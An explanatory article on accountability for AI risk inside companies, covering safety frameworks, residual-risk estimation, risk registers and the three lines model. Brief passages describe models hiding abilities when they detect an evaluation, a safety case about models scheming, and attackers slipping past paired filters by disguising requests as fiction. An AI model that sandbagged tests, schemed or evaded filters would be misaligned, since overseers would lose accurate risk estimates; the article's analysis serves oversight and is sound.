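# Accountability for AI risk inside a company: oversight, mitigation and the reporting of residual risk

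## What accountability for AI risk means inside a company

Companies that build advanced AI make most of the decisions about its risks themselves. Their staff test a new model, judge whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into a network, add safeguards and choose a release date. Accountability for AI risk is the set of arrangements that require these people to explain their decisions to someone who can question them and act on the answers. The arrangements include long-standing corporate bodies, such as boards of directors, and newer measures, most notably the safety policies that AI companies began to publish in 2023. Most attention falls on frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability.

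### An actor, a forum and consequences

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Mark Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as an actor having to explain and justify some piece of conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A forum is any person or body to whom the account is due, such as a boss, a court or an audit office. The article concerns the European Union, but its definition fits a company just as well. It also describes how accountability began as bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required property holders to render a count of what they possessed, and royal agents listed the results in the Domesday Books. The direction has since reversed, so that authorities now account to citizens.

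Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who include consequences in the definition, because without them the actor is only passing on information. Consequences can include a veto over the actor's decision or bad publicity, as well as punishment. They need not come from the forum itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave it to parliament to act. Consequences must be possible, even if none follow in a given case.

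Suppose a tester at an AI company finds that a new model gives real help with a dangerous task, such as growing a pathogen. The tester tells a manager, who thanks the tester and releases the model. Almost none of Bovens's seven elements of accountability are present in this release, even though nobody hid anything and the information reached someone with the power to act on it.

| Element | In the tester's case |
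|---|---|
| An actor and a forum | Present for the testing, since the tester answers to the manager. Missing for the release. |
| An obligation on the actor | Missing. The manager can release the model without answering to anyone. |
| Explanation and justification | Missing. The manager offers thanks and no reasons. |
| Conduct as the subject | Missing. The tester's report concerns the model, and nobody gives an account of the decision. |
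| Questions | Missing in effect. The tester may ask, but the manager need not reply. |
| Judgment | Missing. The tester may disagree, but has no standing to rule on the matter. |
| Possible consequences | Missing. The release stands, whatever the manager's reasons were. |

The manager may have had good reasons. Perhaps the model's help was no better than a textbook's, or a filter would have blocked it for ordinary users. But nobody can find out. If the manager had been required to explain those reasons to a committee with the power to hold the release, and the committee had agreed, the model would still have been released, but the manager would have been accountable for the decision.

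Bovens treats accountability as retrospective, with actors explaining their conduct after the fact. For a dangerous model, the conduct to explain is the decision to release it, and a company can demand an account of that decision before it takes effect, so that the account doesn't come too late. Some countries already require ministers to defend their positions to a parliamentary committee before leaving for a meeting in Brussels, and the ministers may have to change those positions. People who expect hard questions also tend to adjust their plans in advance.

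### What accountability is not

Company documents often use "responsibility" and "accountability" interchangeably. Responsibility is a duty that belongs to someone. The tester was responsible for the test and the manager for the release, and both could take their duties seriously without ever having to explain themselves. French, German and Japanese do not have separate words for the two. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, meaning a good quality in an official or organization, from accountability as a mechanism, meaning an arrangement through which a forum can hold an actor to account. A manager can have the virtue even if the company lacks the mechanism.

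Transparency means making information available. A developer that publishes its test results lets critics examine them, but no particular body has to do so, and the developer doesn't have to answer those who do. Oversight means watching over someone's work with some power to step in. It overlaps with what Bovens calls control, which includes orders and financial incentives. A chief executive who cancels a release has exercised control even if no one has given an explanation.

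Assurance is a check, usually by someone independent, on whether a claim is true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for example, concerns outside assessments that use non-public information from a developer to check the developer's own account. Assurance gives a forum better facts, but the company is accountable only if a forum can act on them.

### The parts of a company

A company's chain of command already contains several forums. Shareholders own the company and elect its board of directors, a small group that appoints and can dismiss the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. The board gives detailed work to committees of its members. An audit committee typically reviews the accounts and the checks behind them, and some boards have a separate risk committee. The chief executive runs the company day to day through senior managers, who each head a part of it, such as research,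 security or sales.

In this chain, staff are supposed to give explanations to managers, managers to the chief executive, the chief executive to the board, and the board to the shareholders. Bovens observes that people in the middle of such a hierarchy are both actor and forum. The manager in the tester's case took on only one of those roles.

A real release also involves several teams. One runs the tests, another builds the filters, and a third has promised customers a date. This makes it hard to tell who is responsible, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. He describes organizational conduct as the product of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions." A forum can hold the whole company accountable, or the person at the top, any member on behalf of all, or each person for their own contribution. Outsiders usually find it easiest to hold the company accountable, because then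 they don't have to work out who did what. Bovens considers individual accountability the most morally adequate, but it requires the company to record each person's contribution at the time.

Another weakness of the chain is that it ends with shareholders, who are a natural forum for decisions that lose the company money but a poor one for harm to strangers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, describes this as a market failure, because many potential AI harms fall on third parties and companies have less reason to prevent damage that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

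The public benefit corporation, a legal form that commits a business to a public benefit as well as to profit, tries to correct for this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to act as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. The strength of that check is open to doubt. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, examines the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure a US company files before selling shares to the public. On Mowshowitz's reading, a special class of share lets the founders largely run the company indefinitely, and the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If that is right, the people the Trust is meant to check can set aside its judgment. Days before the shares began trading in November 2026, ABC News predicted in *Anthropic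 promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that new pressure to deliver profits would test the company's commitment.

### Safety frameworks and the Seoul promises

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it promises to do when it finds them. Under the framework OpenAI had in force in 2025, a model reached the "High" threshold for biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI promised not to deploy such a model until its safeguards had sufficiently minimized the risk.

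METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, compared twelve frontier AI safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development. All twelve included measures that METR classed as accountability, but these varied considerably. At Naver, a working group chose which issues to raise, and the board or its risk committee made the final decision. At Cohere, the chief executive delegated the final word on safety to the chief scientist. Cohere's arrangement establishes who decides, but the chief scientist appears to answer only to the chief executive.

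The documents also change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Anyone judging a release has to establish which version applied that day.

Frameworks became an industry-wide promise at a summit in Seoul, where the British and South Korean governments announced on May 21, 2024 that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had agreed to voluntary commitments. Four more joined later. In AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to proceed only if the residual risk (what remains after safeguards) would stay below them. In extreme cases, they promise not to develop or deploy a model at all.

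The commitments cover internal accountability in a single paragraph. In it, companies undertake to adhere to their other risk commitments, including by developing and continuously reviewing "internal accountability and governance frameworks" and by assigning roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources." Assigning roles identifies the actors, but the paragraph does not specify a forum, who decides whether the resources are sufficient, or any consequence for falling short. Under a later paragraph, companies should explain how, "if at all," outsiders take part in assessing their risks and their adherence to their own frameworks.

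The companies had also promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. As of December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The commitments contain no penalty for missing the date, so these companies faced at most some bad publicity under them.

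### What insiders know and what they stand to gain

Weak promises matter more because outsiders mostly cannot see the risks for themselves. Developers know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues report that much of this stays undisclosed. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), companies also typically use their most capable systems internally for weeks or months before the public can. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for roughly six months before its release. Some insiders work with versions that lack the public product's safety filters.

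Regulators are not in a much better position. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem. To show that a law covers an internal model, a regulator needs facts about the model's training and capabilities, but it cannot demand them until it has shown that the law applies. California now requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the developers write the summaries themselves.

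The people who hold this evidence also stand to gain a great deal of money if the company succeeds. Anthropic's employees held around 1.8 billion stock options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) when its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). The average fixed price was $2.91, and the shares closed that day at $97.17. Together with more than 1.1 billion units of other equity, the options were worth over $270 billion, and each one-dollar rise in the share price adds about $2.9 billion. Employees at OpenAI have a financial stake too. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reported in June that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion.

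None of this proves that money has influenced any particular decision. Owning shares even gives staff a reason to be cautious, since a disaster traced to the company could make the shares worthless. But a share price reflects only the harm that the company itself bears, and others may bear much of it. The gains from release also come sooner and are easier to see. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer that delays a model for further testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival.

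In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, signed an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). The letter states that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about risk and have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. The signatories did not believe that specially designed corporate structures would change this. The letter is testimony from people with a grievance and contains no measurements, but the signatories were among the few people who had seen such companies from the inside.

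### The path a finding should take

In a company that has planned for it, the tester's finding goes into a risk estimate, which covers how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and how much of the risk would remain with safeguards in place, given that safeguards can fail. A named risk owner manages that risk and must answer for it. Someone who does not report to the owner then looks for flaws in the reasoning. Many companies organize this through the three lines model, which separates the people who manage a risk from those who challenge them and from the internal auditors who check both.

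A person or body with the authority to refuse then makes the decision and records the reasons. The action that follows has a date and a named person responsible for it. It may be a repair, a restriction, a delay, or a release with the remaining risk openly accepted. The company describes the whole process in a risk report that people who were not involved can follow, and gives the report to outsiders who can check it.

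In the original case, the finding reached a person who could act, but none of the later steps happened. Better companies may get much further, but outside checks are still incomplete everywhere. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model.

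## Residual risk: how it is estimated, accepted and recorded

A company cannot sensibly accept a risk until someone has estimated how much of it remains after safeguards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) maintains a list of risk terms for any industry, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reprints unchanged. It defines residual risk as the risk that remains after "treatment", which means anything an organization does to change a risk, including dropping the activity altogether. AI companies usually speak of mitigations, safeguards or controls instead. ISO cautions that controls do not always have the intended or assumed effect.

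The list has no entry for inherent risk, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) defines as the level of risk before mitigations. The survey compares AI developers' practices with those of older safety-critical industries, where inherent and residual risk are both standard ideas.

ISO defines risk tolerance as the readiness of an organization or other interested party to bear the residual risk in order to achieve its objectives. Risk acceptance is an "informed decision to take a particular risk", and accepted risks stay subject to monitoring and review. A manager who releases a model without asking what its safeguards miss has not accepted the risk in this sense, because the decision was not informed.

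ISO wrote these definitions for risks that an organization faces, and it defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. A European draft standard, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), focuses on risks to people. It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and harm as injury to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights. Under the draft, whether a risk is acceptable depends on the current values of society. AI providers would have to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but they would decide how much risk to accept.

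### A worked example

Suppose that people make 200 serious attempts a year to misuse a model, and that 1% of the attempts would succeed if the model had no safeguards. The inherent rate is then 2 successes a year. The company adds a filter that screens requests and misses 10% of harmful attempts. It also adds a filter that screens the model's answers and misses 20%. If the filters fail independently of each other, the residual rate is:

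200 × 1% × 10% × 20% = 0.04 successes a year

That is one success every 25 years. But the filters may share a weakness. Perhaps the company trained both on the same examples of harmful requests, so that someone who disguises a request as fiction gets past both. If the second filter misses 80% of what the first one missed, the residual rate is:

200 × 1% × 10% × 80% = 0.16 successes a year

That is about one every six years, or four times as many.

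Testing each filter on its own would not reveal the difference. The second filter could miss 80% of the attempts that got past the first and only about 13% of those the first one blocked, and its overall miss rate would still be 20%. The company has to test the filters together and count what gets through both, which takes many attempts. If testers launch 50, only about 5 will get past the first filter and show how the second handles such attempts. To see 50 such cases, they need to launch about 500.

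A different kind of safeguard is less likely to share the weakness. Ziosi and colleagues describe a hierarchy from product safety that ranks inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last. Both filters are guards. Removing dangerous material from a model's training data is closer to safe design, because a disguised request cannot extract knowledge the model never acquired. Developers still have to show that the removal works.

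The inputs are uncertain too. If the true number of attempts and the true success rate could each be anywhere from half to double the estimate, the inherent rate could be anywhere from 0.5 to 8 a year. With the added uncertainty about whether the filters fail together, the residual rate could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.64 a year. The calculation also treats all attackers alike, but the few people skilled enough to succeed with an unprotected model may also be the best at evading filters. If the filters miss half of these people's attempts, the residual rate is 1 a year, even if the filters stop 98% of attempts overall. To estimate the risk from this rate, the company must also estimate how bad each success would be.

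Even a careful estimate covers only the routes to harm that someone thought of. ISO notes that residual risk "can contain unidentified risk." In the example, the 0.16 leaves out the possibility that a thief copies the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and runs the model with neither filter. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of models that can take in long documents. An analyst who considers only what such a model learned in training will miss the dangerous knowledge that a user can give it afterwards. A company cannot reliably estimate risks it has not identified, but it can search for them, leave a margin for those it misses, and say which routes its estimate covers.

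### How much risk is acceptable

Some older industries set limits on risk in advance. US aviation regulators require that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues convert this to one catastrophe in 114,155 years of flying by a single plane. Ziosi and colleagues report that in the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

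Safety engineers apply the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle to risks that fall between two such limits. A risk in this range is tolerable only if the operator has made every reasonably practicable reduction.

Suppose the company in the example tolerates at most a 10% chance of one or more successes in a year. A rate of 0.04 gives a chance of about 4%, which is within the limit, but a rate of 0.16 gives about 15%, so the decision depends on whether the filters share a weakness. Under ALARP, the company could not accept even the 4% risk just because it is below the limit. If a cheap weekly review of suspicious accounts would halve the remaining risk, the company would have to add the review or explain why it is impractical.

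Risks that are each within their limit can also add up to a large total. If ten independent risks each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year is about 40%. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks tend to judge risks one at a time and often omit a method for judging the total. The total is hard to work out when the harms differ in kind, as financial losses and violations of rights do.

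Most safety frameworks set capability thresholds instead. A capability is easier to test for than a risk, but it is only one part of the risk. In the example, a capability test helps to estimate the share of attempts that would succeed (1%), but not the number of attempts (200), which depends on how many people want to cause harm.

### Marginal risk

Many developers also compare their model with what is already available. Marginal risk is the risk with the new model minus the risk at some baseline. Suppose a rival's public model would let the same 200 attempts produce 0.5 successes a year. Attackers can already use that model, so releasing the company's own might add almost nothing to the total harm. The marginal risk would then be close to zero, although the residual risk of the company's model would still be 0.16 successes a year.

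The comparison is reasonable up to a point, since holding back a model protects few people if the same harm is possible without it. European transport regulators apply a related principle called GAMAB, which requires that a new system bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. But AI developers do not agree on a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues list comparisons with human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models.

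A baseline that moves with every release can hide a steady rise in total risk, which Ziosi and colleagues call a "boiling frog" dynamic. If five companies in turn add 0.05 successes a year and each counts only its own addition, every increase seems small, but the total rises by 0.25. Comparison with rivals also makes a company's added risk look smaller when its competitors are careless. A company can avoid much of this by stating its absolute residual risk next to the marginal figure and by keeping the baseline fixed.

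### Campos and colleagues: from a tolerance to a threshold

Campos and colleagues, who work at or with the AI risk organization SaferAI, designed a process that ties each safeguard to a stated risk tolerance. The developer starts with known risks from published lists and may leave one out only if scientists agree that it is negligible or does not apply. Testers inside and outside the company then look for new risks without a preset list. Analysts turn each risk into a scenario, broken into measurable steps.

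Next, the developer sets a risk tolerance, preferably as a probability multiplied by a severity over a period of time. Where severity is hard to measure, the developer can limit the probability of a specified event, such as a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Campos and colleagues would rather have regulators set these limits through a democratic process. They argue that a company without a stated tolerance still has one, implied by its choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot see it. As of early 2025, they knew of no AI developer that had set an explicit tolerance of this kind.

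The developer then translates the tolerance into two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator measures a sign of danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, such as the share of attacks that get through. The developer pairs each risk threshold with a control threshold. If a model reaches the risk threshold, its safeguards must reach the matching control threshold. Setting any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determines the third.

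In the worked example, a 10% tolerance and an inherent rate of 2 successes a year mean that the filters together may miss at most about 5% of attempts. Filters that fail independently miss 2%, which is within the limit, but filters that share the weakness miss 8%. If the next model is more capable, and 4% of attempts would succeed without safeguards, the limit falls to about 1.3%, and even the independent filters exceed it.

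Campos and colleagues give a fictional example. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the developer must protect it to a stated security level. This would keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. They suggest surveying experts repeatedly to connect test scores with real harm. The experts might judge which task a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large US company rose by ten percentage points.

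After that, the developer implements the safeguards and keeps measuring both indicators during training and after release. Tests should aim for an upper estimate of the model's capabilities, and independent outsiders should check the methods. If the safeguards cannot reach their threshold, development stops until they can. The developer should do most of the planning before the final training run, when it has time to build strong security and no release date is pressing. It can also treat its total risk tolerance as a budget to divide among capabilities, which helps stop many small risks from adding up unnoticed.

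The weak point is the link between a test score and a harm, which Campos and colleagues acknowledge is hard to establish with current methods. If the experts misjudge how much risk a 60% score indicates, the developer can meet every threshold and still exceed the risk tolerance.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, follows a similar sequence but sets no numerical limit on the risk it will accept. Its current policy, version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), covers the company's most capable models. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, counted four editions in 23 months and found that version 3.1 was still the newest in September.

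Google considers a wide range of risks and has identified four areas where it expects severe harm to be most likely. Three concern misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behavior. The fourth covers models that could speed up AI research or undermine human control.

Google assesses inherent risk by checking whether a model, without mitigations, has reached a critical capability level, meaning the minimum set of abilities that could lead to severe harm. For weapons, a model reaches this level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. In the weapons and human-control areas, version 3.1 adds a lower level, called a tracked capability level, for harm that is significant but not severe. Google also sets alert thresholds to detect when a model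 may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

Google carries out a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model, though it may skip this for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. Later versions need another assessment only if they are materially more capable and Google believes the change could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) applies the framework and reports that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end, although it was automating some components.

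A model below every capability level counts as an acceptable risk without any assessment of residual risk. Wrongly placing a model below those levels is serious because the later stages will not catch the mistake.

Security mitigations protect the model's weights from theft and tampering. For all three misuse areas, Google recommends what it calls Security Level 2+, which builds on a scale from the research organization RAND and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Deployment mitigations include training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, verifying users and fixing known ways around the safeguards.

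**Assessing residual risk.** For misuse, Google may consider:

- how well the mitigations work in tests
- how likely misuse is, how bad it would be, and whether attackers could get around the mitigations
- how widely it will release the model
- what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them
- how often similar events have happened and how severe they were

A model at a critical level also needs a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. A developer that writes its own may judge the evidence too favourably. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, by Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, examines Google DeepMind's public argument that a model could not scheme, meaning pursue hidden goals against its developer's wishes. The reviewers found new concerns serious enough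 to affect the scope of the argument.

Google requires an "appropriate governance function" to decide that the residual risk is acceptable before a model is released outside the company. For the AI research and human-control risks, the same decision is required before high-risk use inside the company. Google does not name the body or define "acceptable" in its acceptance rules. It acknowledges that assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and it wants mitigations to be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation." Google can accept security below the recommended level if it judges that security adequate, for example because it matches the protection of similar models elsewhere.

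Google considers marginal risk at this last stage, when it decides whether to accept the risk. It measures misuse capabilities against a fixed baseline, a world without generative AI. In the acceptance decision, however, it may also count a competitor's weaker safeguards in favor of release, and this second baseline changes as competitors change their safeguards.

Google's process would probably catch the shared weakness in the worked example, because it calls for testers to attack the safeguards. But outsiders couldn't tell from the framework whether Google would accept 0.16 successes a year. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judges the new version an improvement but calls its governance section thin and criticizes its reliance on internal judgment. In Google's defense, the science is young, and a judgment can draw on evidence that no formula would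 include.

### Should a company state residual risk in numbers?

Much of the case for numbers comes from Campos and colleagues. It can run as follows:

1. A company that knowingly releases a risky model has compared the residual risk with some limit, even if nobody wrote the limit down.
2. Others can hold the company to the limit only if they can tell whether the risk exceeds it.
3. Words such as "low" and "acceptable" do not allow this, because one person may use them for 0.04 successes a year and another for 0.16.
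4. A number with a range does allow it.
5. Companies can produce numbers that contain real information about the risk.
6. So a company should state its residual risk in numbers.

A challenger can also dispute one input to a numerical estimate, such as the 200 attempts, without rejecting the whole estimate. And a number is much easier to prove wrong than a rating of "low risk". If the company predicts 0.04 successes a year and two happen in the first year, the prediction was almost certainly wrong, because it implied a chance of less than one in a thousand of two or more successes in a year.

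Most of the disagreement is about the fifth premise. Airlines have long records of crashes, but there is no such record of AI catastrophes. Ziosi and colleagues note that historical data are sparse or absent for rare and severe harms, and they single out loss of control, in which a model acts outside human control. One reply is to break a scenario into steps, some of which do have data. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method of this kind by Murray and colleagues, which starts from the risk without AI, divides an attack into stages, estimates how much AI helps at each stage, and combines the results. Researchers have applied it to nine cybersecurity scenarios. The method suits cybercrime, which has decades of records, but for loss of control the estimate at almost every step would be a guess.

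Ziosi and colleagues also warn that numbers can create a false sense of precision. Using vague words instead does not remove the uncertainty, but giving a range helps, and a company can require the person who accepts the risk to explain why the top of the range is tolerable. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin that allows for errors in testing and failures of mitigations. A range can easily be dropped as an estimate is passed up the company. An analyst may write "0.01 to 0.64", while a summary for executives gives only "0.16".

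Attackers are harder to account for than failing aircraft parts because people who want to misuse a model search for gaps and share what they find. Suppose the two filters fail independently, except that for one month a year a public method defeats both. That month contributes about 0.17 successes, and the other eleven together contribute about 0.04. The yearly rate is then five times the original estimate, and most of it depends on how long the company takes to close the gap. A company can include this in its estimate, but it has to measure how quickly it finds and fixes such gaps and update the estimate after release.

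A different error occurs when a model hides an ability because it detects an evaluation. Testers may then record a 1% success rate when the true rate is 5%, and repeating the same test would only make them more confident in the wrong number. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on this problem in its assessment of weapons risks. Numerical estimates can still be defended, because a verbal rating from the same test would be just as wrong, and the company can add a margin and look for evidence from real use. This defense is weaker for loss of control, where the model's honesty is part of what the company needs to estimate.

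Numerical estimates of residual risk make most sense for misuse, where companies can count attempts and test safeguards against them. For loss of control, a rough upper limit with clear reasons may be the best available. The European code allows qualitative estimates as well as numbers. Sometimes the company should admit that it has no useful estimate. This helps whoever decides whether to accept the risk, because it may be a reason to restrict the model.

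### What goes into the risk register

A risk register is a company's running record of its risks and what it is doing about them. Campos and colleagues suggest recording each risk's owner, its inherent and residual levels, the risk and control indicators and how they correspond, the state of the mitigations, and an action plan with dates and responsibilities. Their list does not include who accepted the risk, when the acceptance expires or what would reopen it, so a register with only these entries would not record the decision to accept the risk.

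The person who owns a risk may not be the person who accepts it. The ISO (2022) standard on information-security risk separates approval by risk owners from acceptance of the residual risk, so the register should have a place for each. The board may need to accept the largest risks.

Suppose the company in the example finds the shared weakness and requires users to verify their identity, which halves the attempts to 100 a year. The residual rate falls from 0.16 to 0.08. Its entry might look like this:

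| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Serious misuse through the public product |
| Owner | The head of misuse prevention, by name |
| Estimate | Inherent: 2 successes a year (range 0.5 to 8). Residual: 0.08 (range 0.02 to 0.32). |
| Tolerance | At most a 10% chance of a success in a year. The estimate implies about 8%. |
| Evidence | In a joint test of 500 attempts, 50 got past the first filter and 40 got past both. |
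| Assumptions | Verification halves the attempts. Skilled attackers evade the filters no more often than others. The weights stay secure. The model behaves the same in tests as in use. |
| Accepted by | A named executive, with the date and the reasons |
| Expiry | Three months after release |
| Reopen if | Someone publishes a way past both filters, attempts exceed the estimate, the company changes the model or a filter, or a misuse attempt succeeds |

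At the top of the range, the chance of a success in a year is 27%, well above the tolerance. The executive should give reasons for going ahead anyway, or say what the company will do to narrow the range. If the register contained only the central estimate, its readers would not know to ask for this explanation.

A challenger can use the assumptions to decide what to check. For example, they can check the access logs if they doubt that verification halves the attempts, or hire skilled attackers to test the filters if they worry about such attackers. The company should also set a matching condition for reopening the decision for each assumption, so that it notices when the assumption stops being true. Google does part of this. It may update a risk assessment after incidents that follow a release, and it sends material changes to a safety case back to the governance function for review.

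An expiry date on the acceptance of a risk allows for changes that nobody listed as reasons to review it. When the date arrives, the owner has to make the case for continuing the release, using up-to-date evidence, and someone has to accept the risk again. Without an expiry date, the release continues until someone makes the case for stopping it, which may be difficult once customers depend on the model.

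## Who owns a risk, who challenges it and who audits it

The register entry for serious misuse lists the head of misuse prevention as the owner and an executive as the person who accepted the risk. Neither is well placed to notice a mistake in the estimate, because the owner's team built the filters and the executive probably has customers waiting. Older industries deal with this by having other people challenge the estimate and someone else check whether those challenges work.

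### The three lines model

Most listed companies divide this work according to the three lines model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). People in first-line roles provide the company's products and manage the risks that come with them. Second-line staff, such as those in risk and compliance, give the first line expert help and also monitor and challenge its work. Both lines are part of management. Internal audit, the third line, is independent of management and tells the board how well the other two are working. The revised model (IIA, 2020) also covers the position of outside auditors and other external checkers.

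The IIA shortened "three lines of defense" to "three lines" because decisions about risk also involve seizing opportunities. The first of the revised model's six principles, as listed in CPA Québec's *Corporate Governance*, calls for structures and processes that enable accountability, action and assurance. The board accounts to outsiders for its oversight, management acts, and internal audit provides assurance. In Bovens's terms, the board is a forum to which management must account, and internal audit gives it better information.

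### Real roles in AI companies

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) found little sign of this structure at the leading AI developers. Based on public information, they did not seem to have a chief risk officer, an internal audit function or a board risk committee. Their safety frameworks have since become more detailed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the frameworks of twelve companies, which are the source of the examples below.

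| Line | Who could fill it in an AI developer | An example from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First | Research leads, product managers, the teams that build safeguards, and the executives above them | Microsoft delegates authority over risk to designated senior executives. |
| Second | A risk team, compliance lawyers, and specialists who review the first line's tests | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on capabilities and safeguards and advises the company's leaders. |
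| Third | An internal audit team whose head reports to the board | Microsoft's framework is subject to the company's independent internal audit. |

Under the Anthropic policy in force in 2025, a Responsible Scaling Officer approved training and deployment decisions and oversaw how the company carried out the policy. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether this was a first-line or a second-line role. The difference matters because approving a release is a management decision, so if the officer makes it, someone else has to challenge it.

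### One risk, three lines

For the misuse risk in the register, the head of misuse prevention is in the first line. Their team tests its two filters separately, assumes they fail independently, and records a residual rate of 0.04 successes a year.

A second-line reviewer asks how the team knows that the filters fail independently. The team has no evidence, so the reviewer insists on a joint test, in which 40 of 500 attempts get past both filters. The estimate rises to 0.16, which is over the company's limit. The owner then adds identity checks, which lower the estimate to 0.08, and an executive accepts that level of risk. The reviewer leaves the choice of fix to the owner, because a reviewer who had designed the identity checks would have a reason to defend them at the next review.

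Some months later, an internal auditor looks at the same risk and checks whether the company would catch such a mistake again, without repeating the test. Suppose ten recent releases relied on more than one filter, and the auditor finds records of a joint test for only four. No reviewer was free for the other six, and nobody told the board. The auditor reports that the company's figures for residual risk are less reliable than they look. Schuett describes the same division of work at the top of a company, where the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust those reports.

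### Effective challenge

The reviewer in this example understood the problem and could change the outcome. US bank regulators call this effective challenge. The idea comes from their guidance on models, which in banking are quantitative methods that turn data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. The Federal Reserve's 2011 letter SR 11-7 defined effective challenge as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and bring about appropriate changes. Effective challenge depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence.

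A challenge can fail if any one of these conditions is not met. A reviewer whose bonus depends on an on-time launch has a reason to be lenient. A lawyer with no such bonus may not know that two filters can share a weakness. A third reviewer might report the weakness, but an executive could release the product anyway.

Regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the term "effective challenge" but now calls for expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. It mentions misaligned incentives only as a possible conflict of interest. The older wording, which gave incentives more weight, is more useful for AI companies. A reviewer at Anthropic or OpenAI may report to a different executive from the product team but still own shares that gain value from a successful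 release, and so have much the same financial incentive as everyone else.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, explains in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticize banks for departing from it. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, although the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use them. The guidance was not written for AI developers, and although they can borrow the idea, no bank regulator will make them apply it.

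Suppose the people who build an AI company's filters also decide whether the filters are good enough. They have the competence to judge, since nobody knows the filters better, and they may have influence if executives trust them. But their incentives are poor, because a bad result means that their own work has failed and that they must fix it before launch.

Honest people still tend to test for the attacks they have already thought of. If the team trained both filters on one collection of harmful requests and then draws its test attacks from the same collection, even a test of both filters together may miss a weakness they share. In the test, 10 of 500 attempts might get through, when attackers who disguised their requests in other ways would succeed with 40.

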